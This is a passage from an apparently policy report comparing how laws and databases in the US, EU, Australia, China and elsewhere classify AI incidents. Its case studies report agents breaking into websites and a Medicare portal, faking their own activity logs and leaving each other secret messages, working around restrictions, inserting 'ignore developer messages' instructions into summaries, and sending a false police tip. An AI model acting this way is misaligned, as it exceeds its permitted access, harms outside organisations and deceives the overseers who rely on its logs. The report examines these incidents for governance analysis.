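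Later evidence strengthened the case on the first element. At the end of August, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log comes much closer to deceiving a developer than finding a shortcut does. Snow's conclusion could still be right, because the state could find deception without finding a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. But the example shows how hard the test is to apply within 15 days, because a company may need a long investigation before it knows whether its model deceived it and whether it had to report.

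The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend for companies to report every cyber incident involving an AI developer. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime. If a criminal tricked an OpenAI employee into revealing a password, the state would learn little about AI from a report, and cybersecurity or data breach laws might already require one. In the Hugging Face case, however, the AI company's own models did the hacking, which the company had neither intended nor prevented. Lawmakers could make such events reportable without covering ordinary cybercrime.

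The reporting burden is also a weaker objection here than for telecom outages or car crashes, because SB 53 applies to very few companies and a report under it could fit on one page. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a law that requires so little information can reasonably cover more kinds of event. They would keep narrow categories for duties that require much fuller disclosure.

The public lost little when OpenAI filed no report in California, because the filing would have been short and secret. The details came from OpenAI's own disclosures and from METR and Redwood, which OpenAI allowed to investigate on conditions. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The voluntary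 record is much more detailed than the filing would have been, but it leaves out the company's own conduct, which a regulator would probably have asked about first. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the German website incident or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape of this kind has clearly met the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A lack of reports can't settle this, because a company that ignored SB 53 and a company that had nothing reportable would both file none. The state's first annual summary could show no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though the companies had publicly admitted to several intrusions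 that year. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now say that SB 53 should be stronger.

### Federal reporting in the United States

No federal statute clearly requires AI companies to report such events, which helps explain why their disclosures have been uneven. OpenAI, for instance, waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were breached and the developers themselves.

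The White House began asking for reports in October 2026, after a much less serious failure. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government. The White House's AI task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the defence department, in charge of designing a process.

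The visa applications caused no injury or serious damage and involved no apparent deception of Anthropic, so they would be very hard to fit into the definitions in Article 3(49) or SB 53. If Michael's process borrows either definition, it will probably exclude the kind of event that prompted the process.

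## Which label a failure gets when several laws could apply

When an AI system fails, the company running it usually classifies the failure before any authority hears about it, often on partial facts. The classification can depend on who looks first. A security engineer may see a vulnerability in someone's website, a privacy lawyer may find no personal data and therefore no breach, and a researcher may see an interesting result. The label determines whether the failure is reported, to whom, and by what deadline.

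In EU financial law, the deadline for reporting a major computer incident depends partly on when the bank classifies it as major. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the bank must report the incident within four hours of that classification and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. If the bank classifies it as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification to report it.

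OpenAI handled its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face as a security matter but saw their takeover of a German programmers' website as more like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The distinction has some basis, since the intrusion had security consequences for another company. But the EU's Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while the company can decide when, or whether, to publish a research finding.

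### When one report replaces another

A failure that falls under several EU laws usually requires several reports. If a fault at a hospital exposes patients' records and shuts down its computers, the hospital may owe one report to the data protection authority and another to the cybersecurity authority. If it reports only to the cybersecurity authority, the data protection authority may still learn of the breach. The NIS2 Directive requires a cybersecurity authority to alert its data protection counterpart if it finds a violation of the directive that may involve a personal data breach that must be reported.

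For high-risk systems, the AI Act instead has two exceptions, both in Article 73, that remove most of its own reporting duty. Article 73(9) applies to providers of systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, who already have an equivalent duty to report under another EU law. They need to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations, which are result (c) in the definition of a serious incident. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices, whether or not the device maker's other duty is equivalent.

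If an AI scanner misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, normally within ten days, and files nothing under the AI Act. If the same scanner misses disease more often in patients with darker skin, the manufacturer may have to report discrimination under the AI Act. The device authority would then have the reports of deaths and the AI authority would have the reports of discrimination, although one badly chosen set of training images might have caused both. Anyone who counted only AI Act reports would see the discrimination but few of the deaths.

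The exceptions have a sensible purpose, which is to spare manufacturers from reporting the same death to two authorities. They would leave few gaps in the records if the authorities pooled their files. The Act requires an authority that receives a report of result (c) to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, but it doesn't create a combined record of AI failures.

Article 73(9) is also open to argument because the Act doesn't define an "equivalent" duty. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model might treat its DORA reports as equivalent, but DORA concerns the security and continuity of computer systems, so a model that keeps running while it gives harmful scores may not trigger a report. The bank would be the first to judge whether the exception applied. Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, has no similar exception.

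California's SB 53 could let federal reports replace the state's own entirely. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a company that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's.

The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would simplify filing, but companies would still have to decide which laws applied to a failure. They could send reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws through a single online entry point run by ENISA. The Commission's proposal did not include the AI Act among these five laws.

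### One faulty update at a phone company

An invented example shows how far the labels can pull one failure apart. A phone company in the EU uses an AI platform, built on another firm's general-purpose model, to answer customers and to share out capacity on its network. A faulty update has three effects:

- The assistant shows one customer another customer's bill, with a name, an address and a list of calls.
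- It tells several customers that they can't call 112, the European emergency number, without credit. In fact the call is free.
- The platform cuts internet speeds by 30% for 20,000 people in one district for two weeks.

Nobody is hurt. The table shows whether each effect would require a report under current EU law.

| Test | Another customer's bill | Wrong advice about 112 | Slow district |
|---|---|---|---|
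| Privacy | Yes, within 24 hours | No, it discloses no personal data | No, it discloses no personal data |
| Unlawful content | No, a misdirected bill is not a moderation decision | No, the reply is the company's own and nobody has moderated it | No, there is no content |
| Product safety | No, there is no injury | No, unless it leads to death or serious harm, and even then the law is unclear | No, there is no injury |
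| Telecom and cybersecurity | Probably not, one bill is unlikely to count as significant | Probably not, because emergency calls still connect | Probably not, unless the authority considers the disruption severe |
| AI Act | Probably not, one bill is not a large-scale infringement | No, unless it leads to serious harm | Probably not, because the disruption is reversible |

The only clear duty to report concerns the bill, arguably the least dangerous of the three effects. A 2013 EU regulation requires telecom providers to report every personal data breach, however small, within 24 hours instead of the GDPR's 72. Under the GDPR, an online shop that sent one customer's invoice to another could decide that the risk was too low to report. The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus would repeal the legal basis for the telecom rule. If it also limited GDPR notifications to high-risk breaches,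 the whole update might produce no report.

On paper, customers in the slow district lose 6.7 million user hours, but too few people are affected to meet ENISA's numerical test. EU rules on internet access treat a significant and continuous shortfall in speed as a breach of contract. Each customer therefore has grounds to complain, and the complaints may be the only record of the problem outside the provider.

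Article 73 will have little effect here, even once it applies in practice, because a customer service assistant is not normally a high-risk system. The network software would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, and a tool that allocates capacity may not qualify.

The same wrong answer from the assistant could be recorded very differently if a customer believed it, didn't call an ambulance and died. The maker of the underlying model might have to report the death under Article 55, if the model was one of the most powerful and the maker learned of it. The family might also bring a product liability claim.

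Even then, no form would necessarily connect the three effects. The privacy authority would get a short account of a misdirected bill, and a lawyer might obtain the emergency advice years later. Only the phone company's engineers would know that a single update had caused all three.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how a government can adopt a company's label for a failure. In June, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). When it struggled to find them, it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare,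 the public health insurance scheme.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agency's first request for details comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
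|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber authorities |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
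| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

OpenAI described the event in at least three ways. A spokesperson said the company had found it while reviewing "misaligned model activity" (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The September email concerned a "security vulnerability". *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) called it "a new kind of cyber incident".

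Services Australia received the middle description through a mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. People normally use such a mailbox to report a weakness they have noticed, but OpenAI was reporting one that its own model had already used to read internal files and write a test file on the server. OpenAI disclosed this in the body of the email and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, so a careful reader could have recognised an intrusion.

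Services Australia's staff nevertheless followed the steps for a possible flaw. Over several days they checked whether the vulnerability was real, and their security chief gave other technology executives a "heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". They also began strengthening the system's defences. OpenAI's wording may have slowed the escalation, since the agency adopted the same term, but the documents don't show how fast the agency would have moved if OpenAI had described an intrusion by an AI agent.

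The email sat in the mailbox for about 36 hours, a small part of the total delay. OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks to record the intrusion internally and another 29 days to write to the agency. After staff found the email, the news took roughly eight more days to reach the prime minister's office. A direct call to the national cyber authorities could at most have shortened that last stage.

The lack of personal records probably mattered more. OpenAI had written that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. With no patients to warn, the agency had less reason to treat the email as an emergency. OpenAI corrected this account in its September apology, saying that the model had retrieved credentials, which can sometimes open other systems. It still reported no access to individual patients' records.

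The same OpenAI review covered three other Australian bodies, whose cases show that a label can depend on the victim's own rules. The agents were looking for statistics in all four cases, but only the Medicare case was plainly an intrusion. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's access policies. The material taken from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was apparently public, but the agents had also tried and failed to bypass its access controls, which was a near miss. The fourth body, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, had a public mapping tool that supplied credentials to any browser, and its system returned configuration data and logs.

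### Whether anyone had to tell Australia

On the published facts, Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. The Notifiable Data Breaches scheme applies when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information and serious harm to a person is likely. The evidence so far shows no access to personal information. Even if the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia would have had the duty to report because it held them, and it didn't know about the intrusion until September.

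Other Australian reporting duties have the same limitation. Operators of critical infrastructure must report significant cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72, but a statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and OpenAI didn't operate it. A 2024 law requires businesses to report ransom payments, but nobody paid a ransom here. Under government security policy, however, agencies are expected to report significant incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. Services Australia did so four days after its staff found the email.

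As in the Hugging Face case, the laws written for AI were little help. The intrusion was probably too mild to fall under SB 53, and it is doubtful that the EU's duties cover an unreleased model's intrusion into an Australian website.

Criminal law was another possible category. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Computer crime laws are hard to apply to such cases. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta point out that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Offenders also don't normally have to report their own crimes.

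The *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), gave the event a new label, "AI-driven cyber incident". In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) goes further than "consider". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) states that the review created no duty and set no start date. The public can read the recommendations but not the official account of what went wrong, because the government did not publish the review's findings.

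### A false tip to the police

Some of the events that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 are much harder to classify than the Medicare intrusion, which resembled a cyberattack. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

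In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

None of the main categories fits. Sending a tip exposes no personal data, so there was no personal data breach. A public form invites submissions, so the tip is hard to call an intrusion. The tip injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it was not a serious incident under the EU's definition unless it infringed someone's fundamental rights. It also fell far below the threshold in SB 53. Content law comes closest, because Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give false information to the police. But that offence depends on what the speaker knows and intends, and platforms' removal duties don't apply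 to a message in a police inbox.

A detective might have spent days on the false tip or questioned an innocent person because of it, so the event is a near miss worth recording. For two months, however, the only trace outside Anthropic was apparently a message that looked like spam. The police had the message but did not know that an AI had sent it, and Anthropic could connect it to the model only after finding the event in its own logs.

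### OpenAI's misalignment reports

Companies have begun to create their own categories for such behaviour. After the news about the German website, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing "misalignment incidents", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Misalignment here means roughly that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. On 16 September, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six initial reports.

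The trigger is a model's behaviour, so nobody has to be hurt. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises all six. An unreleased model added instructions to ignore developer messages when it summarised its own context, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another searched public code for exposed access keys and later made up earnings data that it couldn't find. Models also uploaded files to public hosting services, once despite instructions to use only local files. Most of these events probably wouldn't qualify as incidents under any of the laws discussed so far, although an upload containing customers' details could be a personal data breach.

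Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will often involve other organisations, take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay the details further, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice first. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

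This produces a far more useful record than most legal filings, because it describes what the model did and anyone can read it. But OpenAI still decides how to classify each event, and events that affect outsiders are on the slowest publication track. Delaying publication while a victim repairs its system is reasonable, since an early announcement could help attackers, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim. The six reports did not include the Medicare intrusion, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

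Kai Chen, an alignment research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice. Both have a point, because the Code is a reporting standard but would not have led OpenAI to publish the six reports.

OpenAI also has at least two other procedures that could apply to the same event. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on identifying, investigating and externally reporting a "critical safety incident", the term used in SB 53. The *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other organisations' systems. An agent that exploits a flaw in someone else's website could plausibly fall under all three. Staff could publish a report on it as misalignment, notify an authority of it as a critical safety incident,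 or email the website's owner about it as a vulnerability.

### What the choice of label reveals about motive

OpenAI may have called the Medicare intrusion a vulnerability to make it look minor. The term emphasized a weakness in the government's website more than the conduct of OpenAI's model. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that even after Albanese's announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson spoke of helping to address "potential security vulnerabilities". Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the matter. Companies that fear lawsuits also have a reason to choose mild words.

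But much of this has ordinary explanations. OpenAI's disclosure policy favours security mailboxes and national response teams, and generally follows the recipient's procedure. An engineer applying that policy could have chosen the public mailbox without wanting to hide the event. OpenAI says it held back so that it could give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also told the agency about an intrusion that the agency had not noticed, apparently without a legal duty to do so. Australian officials even worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, which suggests they did not think the company was trying to keep it secret.

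The delays at other companies are similarly ambiguous. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Google may have hoped nobody would find out, or it may have considered the incident a problem with a test and seen no reason to publish it.

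There is good evidence that companies choose the labels, that early accounts can be wrong, and that outsiders may repeat a company's wording. The evidence about why a company chose a particular label is much weaker. The documents tabled in Canberra show what OpenAI sent and how officials reacted, but not what OpenAI's staff discussed between recording the intrusion in August and emailing the agency in September.

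## How countries differ in the laws that catch AI failures

Australia had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, and many other countries have the same gap. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. They define AI middle powers as places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still influence how people use them, which excludes the United States and China.

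### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

Five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and kept 101 that deal specifically with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They normally made one record for each section that covered one of four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. A section counted as incident reporting if it asked somebody to notify an authority of harm that met the OECD's definition of a serious incident, so duties to report near misses were left out. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence". A language model drafted most entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

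Of the four subjects, incident reporting was the one most often found to be absent. Of its 105 records, 27 impose or recommend a reporting duty and 78 are confirmed absences. Because the records cover only twenty jurisdictions, the 78 appear to be mainly documents that don't mention reporting, rather than countries without a duty. The totals by jurisdiction are easier to interpret. Eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty, and France and Germany have only the one in EU law. Australia has 45 provisions across the four subjects and the UK has 44, but only two in each country concern incident reporting, compared with three of Israel's eight.

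Many of the 27 duties are also incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty is enforceable only if it has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen have no stated consequence, and only three combine a consequence with a deadline. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives the country's courts 72 hours to report harm from the generative AI they use. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force that required providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

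The number of provisions is a poor measure of how strong a country's rules are. Each section of a document counts as one provision, so a long guidance document can add more to the count than a short statute. Only 12 of the UK's 44 provisions are binding, and none of those 12 applies to a company because it develops a model. Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

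The dataset leaves out most general laws, which is a more serious limitation for anyone studying incident records. So a confirmed absence in a country doesn't mean that its AI failures go unrecorded. Canada has no reporting duty in the dataset, but its privacy commissioner published findings on Grok under an ordinary privacy law within five months.

Eight of the 27 duties use reporting channels that governments built for other purposes, such as financial crime, cyber incidents or health data breaches. This is practical because companies already know where to send reports and the regulator already has power over them. But these channels usually keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that involves no suspicious payment, data breach or outage may not be reportable however much harm it does. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority partly avoided this problem by adapting its trigger.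 It tells financial firms to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises a suspicion, so the AI cases can be found later.

A second comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assessed how prepared 24 countries were at the end of August 2026. It found "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six. To meet that standard, a country needed an official AI incident channel, a legal duty to report, and published evidence that an authority had received or handled a specific incident since 2024. A country whose regulator received hundreds of reports but kept them all confidential would have failed the third requirement. The findings call for some caution because the conference is a Beijing-based international organisation, the report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and China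 is one of the countries assessed. However, the criteria are detailed enough for others to check.

This assessment also excluded general cybersecurity and data protection rules. Both studies are good evidence that reporting duties written for AI are rare, but neither can show how a given country would handle a particular failure.

This section compares how several legal systems treat one example. A general-purpose chatbot tells a user that a toxic chemical is a safe substitute for table salt, and the user spends five weeks in hospital. No personal data has leaked, and nobody has broken into a computer. American doctors described a similar case in 2025.

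### China

Since 1 November 2025, companies and public bodies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents under a single set of national rules. According to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), these incidents can result from defects or failures in software and hardware as well as from attacks. If a faulty AI update shut down a large payment system, the operator might have to report it. India's list of reportable incidents, by contrast, consists mostly of attacks.

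China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are among the shortest anywhere. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, available in English from China Law Library, give operators one hour to report an incident that affects critical information infrastructure. Bodies under the central government have two hours and other operators have four. An operator that can't yet assess the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must file a full analysis of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it learned.

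The authorities could learn a good deal about an AI failure from that final analysis, although the rules don't require the operator to state whether AI was involved. Operators must also get their security and maintenance contractors to agree to report incidents to them. This could help when the company running a system relies on another company to understand it, but a firm that only supplies a model may not count as a maintenance contractor. The rules don't provide for publishing the reports.

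In China, only cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity are reportable. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of one involving the personal information of more than a million people. The chatbot user's poisoning would not qualify, however severe, because the definition of an incident requires harm to networks, information systems or data.

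China also treats harmful content as a type of cybersecurity incident. Its national classification standard, GB/T 20986-2023, lists "information content security" alongside attacks, data incidents and equipment failures. Under a December 2023 draft of the official guide to grading incidents, *网络安全事件分级指南*, illegal or harmful material could reach the highest grade if it stayed on a major site's home page for six hours, if users shared it more than 100,000 times on social media, or if it had more than a million views. This test covered only material that resulted from somebody attacking and altering the site. The same material from a faulty chatbot would not meet the test, though it might fall under a catch-all for other grave threats to public order.

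China's 2023 rules on generative AI are more likely to cover the chatbot's advice. Wei and Heim note that under these rules, providers must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report illegal content to the government. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. The banned content includes false and harmful information, which could include dangerous advice about a chemical, and material that incites subversion or damages the country's image. A count of these reports would therefore mix dangerous mistakes with political speech that would be lawful in many other countries.

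### South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its main safety duties apply to systems whose training took at least 10^26 computing operations, if they also meet tests of technical advancement and potential impact. The companies responsible for these systems must monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But according to Schwab and colleagues, neither the Act nor its implementing decree created a channel for reporting individual serious incidents. A draft notice that might partly fill this gap was out for consultation in July.

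The only Korean reporting provision identified is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which set no penalty. Under these guidelines, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has happened or may happen. Most reporting laws don't cover anticipated incidents, but these guidelines would let a bank report a concern that its trading model could destabilise a market. No equivalent provision would require a chatbot company to report that a user had been poisoned.

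Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, is mainly meant to promote AI. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests. The law sets no penalties and does not require companies to report incidents. Schwab and colleagues found two reporting provisions outside the law, both in a guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. One applies to public bodies and the other to their suppliers, and the reports stay within government.

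Japan's Consumer Safety Act, an older and more general law, may be more useful in the chatbot case. It requires public bodies that learn of a serious accident involving a consumer product or service to notify the Consumer Affairs Agency, which publishes summaries. An injury that needs at least 30 days of treatment can count as serious. Because the Act covers services, there would be less need to decide whether a chatbot is a product, as American courts have had to. But a public body would first have to learn of the poisoning, and somebody would have to connect it with the chatbot.

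Vietnam, which is not in Schwab and colleagues' sample, has gone further with an AI law that took effect in March 2026. The law defines a serious incident as an event in an AI system's operation that causes, or risks causing, significant damage to interests such as life, health, human rights, property or the environment. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and must notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. Reports go through a national online AI portal.

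The Vietnamese law would cover the poisoning fairly directly, and because it includes the risk of damage, it could also cover some near misses. It is too early to judge how well the law works. Systems already in use when it took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The company behind the chatbot would have to tell the medicines regulator about the poisoning only if the chatbot counted as a medical device. Schwab and colleagues found that the country's only operative provision on incident reporting was in a non-binding evaluation template. Companies that followed the template would have reporting procedures but would not have to report anything.

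The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, criticised this approach in *AI incident reporting* (2024). It argued that sector regulators would collect reports of some incidents but that central government would have no up-to-date overview. In particular, the government might not learn about failures of general-purpose models, misuse of AI in disinformation campaigns, or harm from AI companions and therapists. It might also not see clearly the mistakes in its own public services, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

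The government's approach is reasonable because a regulator that already understands medical scanners is better placed to judge a faulty scan than a new AI agency would be. Similarly, an expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that sector authorities can keep pace with the technology better than a legislature can. This argument is much weaker for a product that people use for medical questions, homework and companionship, because no single regulator is responsible for it.

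Britain produces some records without a reporting duty. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. If the poisoned user had died and a coroner in England or Wales had seen a risk of further deaths, the coroner would have had to send a report, normally a public one, to someone able to reduce that risk. There is no comparable public record when an injured user recovers.

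Australia also governs AI mostly through guidance and the laws of particular sectors. The most likely route for the chatbot case is the country's general consumer law, which lists computer software as a type of good. A supplier must notify the government within two days of learning that consumer goods may have caused a death or a serious injury or illness. The company could argue that a chatbot running on its own servers is a service rather than a good. Even if it did report, the notice would be confidential.

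The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could include the reporting duty that the Medicare review asked it to consider.

### Why national counts are not comparable

The table shows which law in each country is most likely to catch the poisoning, or another AI failure that involves neither personal data nor security.

| Country | Most likely law | Recipient | Is anything published? |
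|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2023 generative AI rules, if the advice is "false and harmful" | Government authorities | Not routinely |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, for the largest models only | Ministry of Science and ICT | No individual incidents |
| Japan | Consumer Safety Act, if a public body hears of the injury | Consumer Affairs Agency | Yes, in summary |
| Vietnam | AI law | Authorities, through the national AI portal | No clear duty to publish |
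| United Kingdom | None for an injury; coroners' law for a death | Coroner | Usually, if the coroner writes a report |
| Australia | Consumer law, if the chatbot counts as goods | Consumer regulator | No |

If the same chatbot's answers led to ten people being poisoned in each country, the official totals could differ widely. Vietnam might record ten serious incidents, or one if it treated the model's fault as a single event. China might record one piece of illegal content, because the provider would report the chatbot's answer rather than the injuries. Japan's total would depend on how many cases reached a public body. South Korea and the UK might record none. In that case, anyone who ranked the countries by these totals would wrongly conclude that South Korea and the UK had the safest chatbots.

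Even when countries share a category, different reporting thresholds make their totals hard to compare. A leak of half a million people's data would fall below the example threshold Morgan Lewis gives for a cybersecurity incident in China, though China's personal data law has its own notification duty. In the EU, a leak affecting a single person can be reportable if the risk is serious enough. A Chinese total of cybersecurity incidents and a European total of data breaches would therefore cover events of very different sizes. Sidhu and colleagues observe that recent AI laws also tend to define narrow categories of harm instead of using the general term "AI incident", so including these laws would not by itself make the totals comparable.

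Schwab and colleagues found that every duty in their dataset requires one organisation to report on what it controls, such as its own model or service. No rule makes a public body responsible for combining those reports across providers. If several companies' chatbots recommended the same toxic chemical, each authority could receive an accurate report about one product without learning that the others had recommended it too.

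## How public AI incident databases inherit legal categories

Official totals depend heavily on national law, so anyone comparing AI failures across countries will probably turn to public incident databases instead. The three best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They can record failures that no law required anyone to report. But many of their entries begin with a lawsuit, a fine, an arrest or a breach notice, because those events produce documents that journalists and editors can find.

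### How the three databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AIID, and human editors decide whether to admit it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. Each incident has a numbered record, to which editors attach "reports", meaning news articles, court filings or other source documents. To admit a new incident, an editor must be able to answer yes to five questions:

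1. Did a specific event take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editor answers the third question by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near misses qualify only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. For the same reason, the AIID would usually leave out a case in which a built-in permission check stopped an AI agent from deleting a company's files.

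The AIID normally excludes service outages, however many users lose access, and errors that occur only in testing. It also excludes data breaches that AI did not contribute to, even if the data belonged to an AI project. Breach law, by contrast, applies whether or not AI was the cause.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, when researchers downloaded all of them for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). By mid-November 2026 its home page showed record number 1828, but the numbering only roughly indicates the total because editors merge duplicates. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives the latest annual count of 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Neither figure is final, because the database keeps updating its totals for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global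 annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

Volunteers contribute the entries in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* describes as the largest and most up-to-date crowdsourced collection. In September 2024 it held 622 reports dated 2023 or 2024, and it included most of the AI incidents in the other two databases. Because it also covers controversies, an entry doesn't need a proven harm. One entry is about the more than 56,000 South Korean parents who opposed a plan for AI textbooks. Contributors use inconsistent terminology, which makes the collection harder to sort.

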